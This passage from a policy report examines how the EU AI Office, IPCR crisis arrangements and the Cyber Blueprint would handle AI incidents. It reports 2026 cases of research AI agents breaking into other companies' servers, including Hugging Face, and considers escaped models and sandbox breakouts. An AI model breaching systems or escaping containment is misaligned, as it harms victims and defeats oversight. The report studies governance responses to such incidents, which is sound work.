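The Office also has little power over a model that its developer has never released. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern the market. An interim measure could perhaps prevent a release, but it could not make a laboratory stop running a model internally. If OpenAI's research model had still been breaking into other companies' servers in August, the Commission could have demanded answers about GPT-5.6 Sol and threatened action against OpenAI's products. OpenAI would very likely have stopped the test under that pressure, but the Commission would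 have had no legal power to switch the research model off. The Next Web reported that two members of the US Congress responded to the breach by proposing a law requiring developers of the most expensive models to be able to throttle them or shut them down. The bill would not directly help a European official, but those developers would at least have a way to shut a model down.

The Commission is free to act within hours, but no provision requires it to. Neither the Act's articles on model providers nor the procedural rules require the Office to keep officials on call at night and at weekends. The Office may have arranged something similar informally, but a provider that discovered an attack on a Saturday would have no legal assurance that anyone would read its report before Monday.

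The Office's powers over models apply to providers, from whom it can demand evidence. They give it no authority over an organisation just because it was attacked, so the Office could only ask Hugging Face to disconnect its servers or a hospital to hand over its logs.

### What the July amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* noted that the Omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties that already applied to general-purpose models. It also did not rewrite the Commission's powers over those models. It expanded the AI Office's work on AI systems and gave the Office several powers over those systems that it lacks over the models inside them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the new powers.

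| Power | General-purpose model | AI system that the Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | No express power | Yes, if they are in the EU |
| Order a company to keep data and documents | No express power | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties until a company complies | No express power | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Have the product withdrawn or recalled | Yes, by a request that a fine can enforce | Yes, after notifying the national authority |

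During an inspection, officials can examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission, the Office must ask for it. If a company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help and can call in the police. Inspectors could visit an American company's office in Dublin, for example, but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where the engineers who understand the incident might well work.

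The power to order a company to keep its data could be particularly useful after an incident. The rules for models do not expressly let the Commission order a provider to do this on the first day, but it could achieve a similar effect by immediately requesting the logs.

The AI Office might legitimately use its stronger powers over ChatGPT to investigate the underlying model if the incident involved ChatGPT itself. This would be much harder to defend if the incident occurred in an internal sandbox and had nothing to do with ChatGPT, because the inspection power exists to enforce the rules on AI systems.

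The amendment therefore gives the Office more power after an incident with a finished product than after one with a model alone. There is no obvious safety reason for the difference. The lawmakers extended to the Office the powers that national market surveillance authorities already had over products, and did not change the separate chapter on models.

### The first requests for information

The Commission's procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

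Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is slightly confusing because, under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 has no such category for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and a provider that ignored the letter because of its title could be fined under Article 101.

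Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, described the first requests in two speeches in October. She said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin reported that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office was plainly thinking about the summer's breaches, but Virkkunen did not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

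News reports date the requests to those two companies to October, which appears to conflict with 24 August. Most likely, the Office sent two rounds of requests, with general questions to many providers in August and specific questions about the breaches to OpenAI and Anthropic later. Stanciuc places the second round in October. Virkkunen gave her second speech on 14 October, the day Euronews broke the story, but her remarks do not necessarily confirm it because they fit the August round just as well.

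The later requests also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, which matters for the Commission's theory about escaped models.

### Requests and formal proceedings

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that, according to its sources, formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that a Commission spokesperson had replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not announced any proceedings by then, although several headlines since October had said it was investigating the two companies.

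Both descriptions are defensible. The Commission can use its powers to gather information without opening proceedings, and in ordinary language a regulator that demands documents about a breach is investigating it. But "proceedings" has a narrower meaning in the Commission's procedural rules. The Commission opens them with a view to a possible fine and must close them by formal decision if it finds no grounds for one.

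The Commission can already demand documents and test models, so opening proceedings would add little to its power to find out what happened. It would mainly signal to the companies and everyone else that the Commission is seriously considering a fine. It would not mean that either company had broken the law.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the Hugging Face breach, which happened before the power to impose fines began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate assessment of the risks from internal testing. That may be one reason the reported case concerns risk assessment more than a failure to report. Misleading answers to this autumn's requests would be a separate ground for a fine, and the timing objection would not apply because they would come after 2 August.

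### How many people do this work

Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Shortly before 2 August, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. The two figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting, or some people may have left. Either way, about 40 people, not 140, do the work that matters most after an incident with a powerful model.

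Forty people can read an incident report carefully and question a company about it. They would struggle to evaluate several models at once, follow up the August requests and prepare two cases against companies with excellent lawyers while also responding to a new attack. The Office can bring in outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, but these additions help more with evaluations than with a crisis at the weekend.

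In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Two months later, the Parliament and Council amended the Act to require that the Office have adequate resources. The amendment's recitals mention enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But the requirement applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any money, and the same amendment gave the Office many more AI systems to supervise.

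### Whether the Office should do more in an emergency

In July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts published an open letter urging the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said of the Hugging Face breach, "we got lucky this time". Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained, "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission says OpenAI informed it before the announcement. Both statements can be true, because the Office does not have to pass a confidential report on to the Parliament.

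The pace since then partly supports the critics. More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. This is not slow for an enforcement case, since EU competition cases often take years. But the same pace would be useless during an attack, and the Office's preference for dialogue is not a sign that it is preparing to work much faster.

There are good reasons, however, for the AI Office not to direct the response to a crisis. It has expertise in AI models but not in running hospitals or power grids. If it directed the response to an attack, it might later have to judge a company for actions the Office itself had ordered. Companies also have to give the Office unwelcome information, and they are already cautious about doing so because it can fine them. Emergency decisions such as cutting off a network or closing an airport belong to national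 authorities, which answer to voters for them.

These reasons are persuasive about command, but they do not excuse slowness in restricting a dangerous model across the whole EU market, which only the Commission can use the Act to do. If an attack depended on a model that its provider was still offering, and the provider refused to act, every hour before the Commission's decision would matter. To prepare, the Office would need only a few officials on call, a draft decision that lawyers had already checked, and an agreed way to consult the Commission's leadership at night.

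## The EU's integrated political crisis response arrangements

If criminals used an AI model to disable hospitals in several countries, the AI Office could deal with the model's provider. Governments would still have to agree on what to tell the public, whether to lend each other staff and equipment, and how to respond if another state was behind the attack. They would probably coordinate this through the integrated political crisis response (IPCR), a set of meetings, reports and communication channels that the Council presidency can activate in a major crisis.

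The EU started building these arrangements after the terrorist attacks in the United States (2001), Madrid (2004) and London (2005), and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. According to the Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, the Council adopted a first version in 2006 and IPCR itself in 2013. A dedicated legal act, *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018), now sets out the rules.

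### What counts as a crisis, and who decides

Under the Decision, a crisis is a situation with "such a wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it needs timely coordination and a response from the EU's political leaders. Because of the "or", an event that has harmed few people can still qualify if it is politically important enough. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or affected countries and lists no causes. The crisis can begin inside or outside the EU.

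Requiring a political response narrows the definition considerably. If a chemical leak killed fifty people in one city and the national authorities could cope, ministers from the other 26 EU countries might have nothing to decide.

The presidency decides whether to activate IPCR. Any member state can invite it to do so, but the presidency can decline. Before activating IPCR, it must normally consult the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, as appropriate, the affected governments, but it does not need their consent.

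IPCR can also start without a decision by the presidency. The Council's General Secretariat (its permanent staff), the Commission and the European External Action Service (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service) can jointly activate the lower of IPCR's two levels after consulting the presidency. The Commission cannot do this alone, even if its AI Office is the only public body that knows about an incident.

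Practice can change every six months because each new presidency has so much discretion. In the Council of the EU's *IPCR working methods under the Swedish Presidency* (2023), Sweden said it would reserve IPCR for acute crises with broad consequences and use ordinary working groups for most other matters. It also said it would consider closing activations that no longer required urgent coordination.

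### Monitoring, information sharing and full activation

IPCR has three modes, although only the second and third count as activation.

| Mode | Who can start it | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The General Secretariat, with the presidency's agreement | A page on a shared web platform, where governments and EU bodies can post existing reports |
| Information sharing | The presidency, or the General Secretariat, the Commission and the EEAS together | A dedicated crisis page and new situation reports |
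| Full activation | The presidency | The same, plus regular crisis meetings that prepare proposals for EU action |

Monitoring is voluntary and takes little effort. A member state, the Commission or the EEAS can ask for a monitoring page. Information sharing takes more work because it obliges the Commission and the EEAS to produce reports, according to a booklet from the Council of the EU. This mode is meant to establish what is happening and prepare for possible full activation. In full mode, governments begin to work out what the EU should do.

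The presidency can move between the two levels of activation at any time and does not have to start with the lower one. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the French presidency went directly to full activation on 27 February.

### How information reaches ministers

The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which also coordinates disaster relief, is the contact point for IPCR. It works around the clock, according to the European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025). Its officials are in the Commission's civil protection department, not in the AI Office.

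Governments and EU bodies also exchange information on the web platform, which the Council's staff manage. Only people designated by the member states, the Council's General Secretariat, the Commission, the EEAS and relevant EU agencies can use it. Nobody else may see the contents unless the member states' ambassadors explicitly agree. Material above the EU's lowest level of classification must go through other channels, which could delay sharing if the best evidence about an attack came from an intelligence service.

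The Commission and the EEAS use this information to write the situation reports, officially called integrated situational awareness and analysis (ISAA) reports. These cover the current situation, the measures that governments and others have taken, and how the crisis might develop. The presidency guides the writers on what decision-makers need. The reports are for limited circulation, so the public does not normally see them.

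During the 2015 migration crisis, the Commission's home affairs department led the drafting, according to a brief by EUISS, the EU's security research institute. The Decision does not name a lead department for each type of crisis. If an AI model caused a blackout, the Commission would have to choose between its AI, energy and civil protection departments, or have them work together.

The reports also depend on what governments are willing to share. Member states must "endeavour" to contribute relevant information in good time, but the EU treaties let them withhold anything whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. A government that knew which model the attackers had used could therefore withhold that information.

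The presidency discusses the reports at informal roundtables. It chooses who attends, but must invite the Commission, the EEAS and the office of the President of the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. It can also invite outside experts, non-EU countries, international organisations and member states, either all 27 or only the worst affected. Most roundtables take place at working level, but ambassadors or ministers can attend instead if the matter is important enough.

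In information-sharing mode, the presidency can call a roundtable to assess the situation and consider whether full activation is needed. In full mode, roundtable participants draft proposals for action. They can adopt operational conclusions, but according to the Swedish presidency's note, a roundtable is not a decision-making forum. The Council makes formal decisions.

Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, oversees the process and prepares the Council's meetings. The presidency must inform Coreper without delay of the main features of a crisis and the intended procedure. Ministers then decide on the proposals, and national leaders can take over if the crisis is serious enough. The presidency must also tell the European Parliament that it has activated IPCR, but the Decision gives the Parliament no part in the response.

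### The solidarity clause

Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, known as the solidarity clause, requires the EU and its member states to "act jointly in a spirit of solidarity" if a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster strikes one of them.

Once a member state has invoked the solidarity clause, the presidency must immediately activate IPCR in full mode and keep it there as long as the invocation remains active. A member state can also invite the presidency to activate IPCR without invoking the clause, but the presidency then decides whether to do so. The Council's list of IPCR activations does not attribute any of them to the clause.

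The words "man-made disaster" could well cover a catastrophe involving AI. If an AI agent shut down a power grid while pursuing some other goal, with no human attacker, it would be hard to call this a terrorist attack, but it might still count as a man-made disaster. A government would probably hesitate to invoke the clause for anything less severe. It could request an ordinary IPCR activation first, since IPCR can be in use before, during and after the clause is invoked.

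In their preparedness strategy, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief promised to "further operationalise" the clause and include it in regular exercises. They also wrote that the EU must become able to deploy all available means to support a member state, possibly including military resources that governments make available. This suggests the Commission did not think the EU was ready to deliver everything promised in the clause.

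### The crises that have triggered IPCR

By October 2026, presidencies had activated IPCR for seven crises, according to the Council's list and its other records.

| Crisis | Information sharing from | Full activation from | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 30 October 2015 | November 2015 | Still in full mode |
| COVID-19 | 28 January 2020 | 2 March 2020 | Ended |
| Russia's war against Ukraine | Not used first | 27 February 2022 | Still in full mode |
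| Earthquake in Türkiye and Syria | Not used first | February 2023 | Ended |
| Middle East | Not used first | 19 October 2023 | Still in full mode |
| Interference in the European elections | 24 April 2024 | Never | Ended |
| Hantavirus outbreak | 14 May 2026 | Never | Monitoring only |

European Sources Online (2015) gives the date of the first activation. The Middle East activation began with three days of monitoring. Cyprus also opened monitoring for an Ebola outbreak on 1 June 2026, but never activated IPCR for it.

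No cyberattack or technical failure appears on the list. The closest case is the activation before the 2024 European elections, which concerned foreign interference. A week earlier, national leaders had asked EU institutions and national authorities to cooperate on risks that included disinformation spread with the help of AI. Belgium, which held the presidency, then activated IPCR to help these bodies share information. AI was one of several possible methods of interference, so this case is only weak evidence of how a presidency would treat an accident or attack caused by a model.

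The EU has rehearsed cyber crises, though. The Decision's introductory paragraphs mention earlier IPCR exercises based on cyberattacks and on hybrid threats, which combine different kinds of hostile action. The EU's latest large crisis exercise, from 19 October to 20 November 2026, also used a hybrid scenario, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026). Officials have therefore practised for something close to an AI-enabled attack, but they have never activated IPCR for a real one.

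An activation can outlast the emergency that caused it. The one for migration has been in full mode for almost eleven years. This has some practical value, because a presidency can use an existing activation to call a meeting about a related emergency. Cyprus did so in 2026 to discuss the effects of events in Iran on European security, energy and transport, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Emergency activation of EU's IPCR mechanism for Iran following Cyprus Presidency request*. But when full activation lasts for a decade, people can't learn much from it about how urgent a crisis is, so Sweden's concern about this in 2023 seems reasonable.

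### What each mode produced during COVID-19

The pandemic shows best how the two levels of activation differ. China reported the first cases at the end of December 2019. Croatia, which held the presidency, activated information sharing on 28 January 2020 and moved to full activation on 2 March, 34 days later. (The Council's list of activations gives December 2019 and the Finnish presidency for the first step, but the Council's documents from 2020 contradict this.)

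In the first phase, the Commission and the EEAS produced reports and governments shared information on the web platform. Croatia also held a high-level video conference on 7 February and a special meeting of health ministers on 13 February. The ministers called for better cooperation and asked the Commission to explore how to help countries obtain protective equipment. These meetings took place alongside IPCR, since a presidency can convene ministers without activating it.

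Known COVID-19 cases in the EU rose from about 40 on 13 February to more than 3,500 by 5 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs* (2020). Most of the later infections came from transmission within Europe, not from travellers. In a Council of the EU paper for health ministers (2020), Croatia gave this change as one reason for full activation, along with the first deaths and continuing uncertainty about the disease. By then the outbreak also affected civil protection, the economy and help for citizens abroad, so health ministers could no longer deal with it alone.

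Full activation brought roundtables to identify gaps between sectors and prepare EU measures, according to the press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *COVID-19 outbreak* (2020). It is hard to say how much the roundtables achieved in the first weeks, because ministers and national leaders were also meeting constantly in their usual formats. For example, the leaders agreed at their own video conference on 17 March to restrict non-essential travel into the EU.

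The clearest result came on 26 November 2021, when a high-level roundtable met to discuss the new Omicron variant. After hearing from the EU's disease control agency, governments agreed to apply an "emergency brake" of urgent restrictions on travel from seven southern African countries, including the suspension of flights. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that they agreed to lift it at another roundtable on 10 January 2022. Governments could impose the brake quickly partly because they had already adopted a recommendation that described it and when to use it.

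Governments have no agreed set of restrictions to apply to a dangerous AI model. If a roundtable met tomorrow about an AI-enabled attack, the participants would probably spend the first meeting discussing who had the power to do what.

The Decision sets no waiting period and would allow a presidency to act within hours. The 34-day interval in 2020 reflected Croatia's judgement of the outbreak, and France's decision on Ukraine took three days. A 34-day delay would be far too long for a fast cyberattack. OpenAI's agents, for example, spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

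### What IPCR cannot do

IPCR does not command anyone, and the Decision gives it no rescue teams, cyber specialists or budget. The Commission and the EEAS have to produce the situation reports with their existing resources. When governments agreed on the Omicron travel restrictions, each still had to apply them itself.

IPCR works alongside the EU's specialised arrangements. Civil protection, health and cyber networks continue their own work and feed information into it. In a cyber crisis, IPCR coordinates the response only at the political level, above the technical and operational levels described in the Council of the EU's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025).

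The Decision places no duties on companies. The presidency could invite OpenAI or Anthropic to a roundtable as a relevant stakeholder, but it could not make them attend, answer questions or switch off a model. An invited company could not read the web platform either. If ministers agreed that a model should go offline throughout the EU, the Commission would still have to use its powers under the AI Act, unless the provider took the model offline voluntarily.

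An IPCR meeting can still be useful even if it has no legal power. In a crisis that affects hospitals, electricity and public order at the same time, much of the damage can come from governments giving contradictory advice or competing for the same equipment, and a meeting can help with that. Such a meeting also gives the Commission political support for a difficult decision, such as restricting a model on which many European businesses depend.

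### When an AI incident would qualify

The Decision does not mention AI, but its definition of a crisis is broad enough to include an AI incident. It also avoids several problems with the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Council presidency does not need to establish whether the damage is irreversible, whether a model was on the market or whether its provider broke the law. The presidency could therefore act even if an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory and spread through European networks.

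The presidency could activate IPCR without knowing that AI was involved. If hospital systems failed in five countries, it could act on the failures alone, and investigators could identify the model later. This is probably the most likely way for an AI incident to reach IPCR.

Many serious incidents under the AI Act would be far from crises. Unlawfully rejecting one job applicant might be enough for a report to a supervisory authority, but no Council presidency would convene ambassadors over it. National authorities and the AI Office would usually handle even a death caused by a chatbot.

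Full activation would require an incident with broad effects or great political importance, and governments would need something to decide together. The second condition might be harder to meet. Suppose criminals were using a model to attack banks across Europe, and its provider could stop the attacks by withdrawing one feature. The Commission could deal with the provider, and a meeting of 27 governments might add little. But if the attacks had already closed the banks, ministers would have to discuss cash supplies, payments and public messages, and IPCR would be much more useful.

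The Hugging Face breach probably did not meet these conditions. It worried politicians and exposed serious failures, but the agents' attack on the company had ended before it became public, and there was no widespread disruption in Europe for governments to manage. The Council's list had no entry for it by October. If the agents had been moving through European hospital networks when OpenAI made its announcement, the case for activation would have been strong.

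The hantavirus case suggests that information sharing could start much earlier. Cyprus activated the information-sharing mode on 14 May 2026 even though the EU's disease control agency rated the risk to the general population in Europe as "very low", according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus activates EU's crisis response mechanism over hantavirus* (2026). Cases were rising worldwide, and the presidency wanted governments to share information and prepare. The activation lasted 50 days. By the same reasoning, a presidency could activate IPCR after a credible warning that a dangerous model was out of control, before it had harmed anyone in Europe.

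The comparison with a virus has limits, because governments had an expert assessment of the hantavirus risk from an EU agency that routinely assesses diseases. With an AI model, the best information might be in the provider's logs and a confidential report to the AI Office, so someone would need to tell the presidency that there was a problem and how serious it was.

A presidency might also reasonably wait, because announcing an activation could frighten people before officials had useful advice, and repeated activations for incidents that came to nothing would make the next one easier to ignore. A monitoring page avoids most of these problems but produces no new analysis, so it would help little if governments had no reports to share. Information sharing seems the better choice for a credible warning about a model that might spread quickly, because the main difficulty would be finding out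 what was happening.

### Changes since 2025

The 2018 Decision was still in force in July 2026. Recent reforms have focused on the bodies and procedures around it.

The Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 criticised EU crisis management as mostly reactive and fragmented across institutions. It proposed a "crisis dashboard" to bring together warnings from different sectors, and a stronger Emergency Response Coordination Centre that would study how one emergency could cause another. Agence Europe reported that the Commission also announced a crisis coordination hub to support member states. EU Monitor's *Toelichting bij COM(2025)548* (2025) describes the Commission's July 2025 proposal for a new civil protection law, which would replace the one the coordination centre works under. The dashboard could be useful for AI incidents if it included warnings from the AI Office, but the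 strategy's description does not mention them.

The Emergency Security Protocol, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed in September 2026, may change crisis coordination more directly. It would let any member state call a meeting of member states for fast consultations about a serious security threat. At present, a government that wants IPCR activated without invoking the solidarity clause has to persuade the presidency. The protocol could help a small country that is attacked first, before other governments are convinced that the attack concerns them.

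In *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (EUISS, 2026), Sijbren de Jong argues that the EU already has enough instruments and needs to combine them better. He asks who would prepare the response options, who would choose between them and how the proposed protocol would make the EU faster than it is now. Without good answers, governments could meet earlier but still have nothing ready to decide.

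It is also unclear whether the protocol would cover an AI accident. De Jong discusses it as a response to hybrid threats such as sabotage, drone incursions and cyberattacks, which normally have a hostile state or group behind them. A government dealing with an escaped model might not know for days whether anyone had intended the attack.

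## The EU blueprint for cyber crises

The worst AI incidents of 2026 were intrusions into computer systems. If a future incident became an emergency, governments would probably treat it first as a cyberattack. The EU's plan for large cyberattacks is the Cyber Blueprint, a Recommendation (C/2025/3445) that the Council of the EU adopted on 6 June 2025. It sets out what technical teams, crisis managers and politicians should do, from the first signs of an attack to the recovery.

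The blueprint replaced a 2017 version. According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2025), the Commission issued that version in response to major incidents such as WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017.

The Commission called the Blueprint "a non-binding instrument" when it proposed the new version, and nearly every provision in the final text describes what somebody "should" do. A national authority that did not report an attack could not breach the Blueprint, though it might breach NIS2, the binding directive that governs the main networks involved.

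### What counts as a cyber crisis

The Blueprint has four definitions, each narrower than the one before:

- An **incident** compromises data, or services that people reach through computer networks.
- A **significant incident** has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation concerned, or considerable damage to others.
- A **large-scale cybersecurity incident** causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or has a significant impact on at least two member states.
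- A **cyber crisis** is a large-scale incident that has become so serious that the EU's internal market cannot function properly, or that threatens public security and safety in several member states or the whole EU.

If an AI agent encrypted the records of a Belgian hospital group, that would be a significant incident. It would become a large-scale incident if Belgium could not cope, or if the agent also did serious damage in the Netherlands. If hospitals in several countries had to turn away emergency patients, it would probably be a cyber crisis.

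Like IPCR, the blueprint does not require anyone to show that the damage is irreversible or that the model was on the market. The Hugging Face breach was clearly an incident and probably a significant one. It is less likely to have been large-scale, since the Commission was still asking in the autumn whether it had affected EU-based organisations.

But the Blueprint's definitions cover only emergencies that compromise data or computer services. However many people died, the Blueprint would not apply if somebody used a model to help make a biological weapon.

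### The technical, operational and political levels

| Level | Main bodies | The Commission's role | What can take an incident higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | National response teams, the CSIRTs network, ENISA, CERT-EU | Observer in the CSIRTs network | The CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe that the incident may be large-scale |
| Operational | National crisis authorities, working together in EU-CyCLONe | Member or observer of EU-CyCLONe, and its link to other crisis arrangements | EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council, and the presidency can activate IPCR |
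| Political | The Council and the EU's foreign policy chief | Gives its view on activating IPCR and helps write the situation reports | |

At the *technical* level, each member state has at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which examines compromised machines and helps victims repair them. CERT-EU does similar work for the EU's own institutions. These teams all belong to the CSIRTs network, where they share their findings, so defenders in Spain can learn about an attack technique that investigators identified in Poland. ENISA runs the network's secretariat and helps it combine the national reports for the operational level.

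These teams are good at finding out how an intruder got in, but without the provider's logs they would find it much harder to tell which AI model was responsible, as the RubyGems case showed.

EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, works at the *operational* level. Its members are the national authorities that manage cyber crises. They assess the consequences of an attack, propose ways to limit the damage and prepare information for politicians, such as which countries have lost hospital services and which other services are likely to fail next.

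The Commission is a full member of EU-CyCLONe only when a potential or actual large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers. Otherwise it is an observer. It also passes information between EU-CyCLONe and the crisis arrangements for individual sectors, and should propose options for a joint response when an attack affects several sectors, for example if an attack on the electricity grid stopped trains and closed hospitals.

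The Blueprint lists the arrangements for each sector. Health has about a dozen, electricity has a coordination group and aviation has a crisis cell. But the entries for digital infrastructure, ICT service management and digital providers, the sectors closest to AI companies, are all marked "n/a". This may be deliberate, since the Council wanted to avoid new sectoral bodies that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work.

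At the *political* level, the Council can ask for briefings and decide on measures, including a diplomatic response or sanctions against those behind an attack. Sanctions would be of little use if an AI agent had escaped from a badly configured test, because there would be no hostile government to punish. If the presidency fully activates IPCR, it should consider inviting EU-CyCLONe to the roundtables.

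### What moves an incident up a level

Under the Blueprint, the CSIRTs network should share information with EU-CyCLONe when an incident could become large-scale, and EU-CyCLONe should use that information to brief the Council. But escalation is not automatic. Each network decides for itself whether to activate, and the presidency usually decides whether to activate IPCR.

This flexibility makes sense, because an attack on a major port could worry ministers before anyone understood its technical cause. EU-CyCLONe would not have to wait for the CSIRTs network to activate first. But it also makes escalation depend on judgement, and governments may judge the same attack differently.

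EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common scale of severity. The scale should reflect the effect on services, the number and importance of the organisations affected, the consequences for other infrastructure, and the financial, reputational and political damage. Until governments share one, they may rate the severity of the same incident differently.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed changes to NIS2 and to the law that governs ENISA. The proposals would strengthen the agency's operational mandate, including by having it take an active part in both networks, according to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), a report from EuRepoC, a European research project that tracks cyberattacks.

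### Preparation, communication and recovery

Before a crisis, governments should have national response plans, take part in exercises and share information about threats. They also need a secure way to communicate with each other during an attack. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a set of compatible tools for this, and the Council, the Commission, the foreign policy chief and the two networks should agree on the set by the end of 2027. Governments and EU bodies should also prepare for crises in which the internet or telephone networks fail.

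Each government decides what to tell its population during a crisis, though governments and the Commission should try to coordinate their messages. This could be difficult in an AI incident if some governments publicly identified a model as responsible and others thought the evidence was too weak to do so.

During recovery, governments and companies work together to restore data and services. EU-CyCLONe should then list the lessons learned. ENISA can also write a review of an incident's causes and effects if the Commission or EU-CyCLONe requests one and the member state concerned approves. Such a review could be valuable after an AI-enabled attack, but the Blueprint gives ENISA no power to demand the AI provider's logs.

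### AI is missing from the text

The text of the Cyber Blueprint never mentions artificial intelligence, the AI Act or the AI Office, whether in its recitals, its 82 numbered points or its lists of relevant bodies, crisis mechanisms and laws.

The Blueprint could have included the AI Act, which had been in force for ten months when the Council adopted the Blueprint. The Act's reporting duty for model providers began less than two months later. The drafters probably saw no need to discuss AI because they classified attacks by their effects rather than by the tools involved.

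This omission does little harm to the technical response, since a response team has to isolate a compromised server whether a person or an AI agent broke into it. It matters more for sharing information. Under the Blueprint, "all actors" should tell the relevant networks about signs of a large-scale incident. The AI Office presumably counts as an actor because it is part of the Commission, but the Blueprint gives it no contact point, form or deadline for passing on what a model provider has reported.

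The Council can fix this without rewriting the Blueprint. The Commission must review the text only once every four years, but the Council can adopt guidelines sooner if exercises reveal gaps. EU-CyCLONe was also supposed to draw up detailed diagrams by June 2026 showing how information moves between the bodies involved, and to update them when necessary. Adding the AI Office to those diagrams would help and take little work.

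### The reports that start a cyber response

Most of the information in this system begins with the organisations under attack. NIS2 covers 18 sectors, which the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists. They include energy, transport, banking, health, water, digital infrastructure and public administration. An organisation covered by NIS2 must report a significant incident to its national response team or authority in three stages:

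1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. This states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact.
3. Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause, the effects and the measures it has taken. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report first.

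If a hospital discovered an intrusion at 9 am on 1 March, its early warning would be due by 9 am on 2 March and its notification by 9 am on 4 March. If it sent the notification on 4 March, the final report would be due by 4 April. The authority or response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours if possible, and advise the hospital if it asks.

NIS2 reporting is therefore much closer to crisis response than AI Act reporting is. But none of the three stages specifically requires the victim to identify an AI model. A hospital might mention one in its final report if it knew a model had caused the attack, but that report could come more than a month after the intrusion.

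The system also depends on national laws, because NIS2 is a directive that each country has to write into its own legislation. Governments had until October 2024 to do this, but in July 2026 the European Commission was still telling them to transpose and implement the rules "as a matter of urgency".

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies that make hardware and software to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026), and most of the Act's other requirements follow in December 2027.

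The first two deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Manufacturers report through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA. If a report could help manage a large-scale incident, ENISA informs EU-CyCLONe. An AI company's report under this law would therefore have an established route to the cyber crisis managers, unlike its report to the AI Office.

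### Whether these duties cover frontier AI providers

NIS2 does not list the development of AI models among its 18 sectors. Some model providers fall under it because of their other businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell cloud computing, which is part of the digital infrastructure sector.

OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. Customers mostly use their models over the internet, and NIS2's recitals treat software supplied this way as a form of cloud computing. A national authority could therefore argue that a hosted chatbot or API is a cloud service. The companies could answer that they sell answers from a model, whereas NIS2's definition concerns access to shared computing resources. The authority's argument seems reasonable, but so does the companies' objection.

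Even if NIS2 covers an AI provider, the provider only has to report incidents that significantly affect its own services. If criminals used Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, but Anthropic might not, because its service might still be working normally. OpenAI would more likely have to report the July 2026 compromise of its infrastructure, if that compromise could have severely disrupted services to customers.

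The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements". A chatbot app for a phone or computer should qualify, and the model on the provider's servers may count as part of the product if the app cannot work without it. A model that customers reach only through a website or an API is less likely to be covered, because an online service by itself is not normally a product under the Act.

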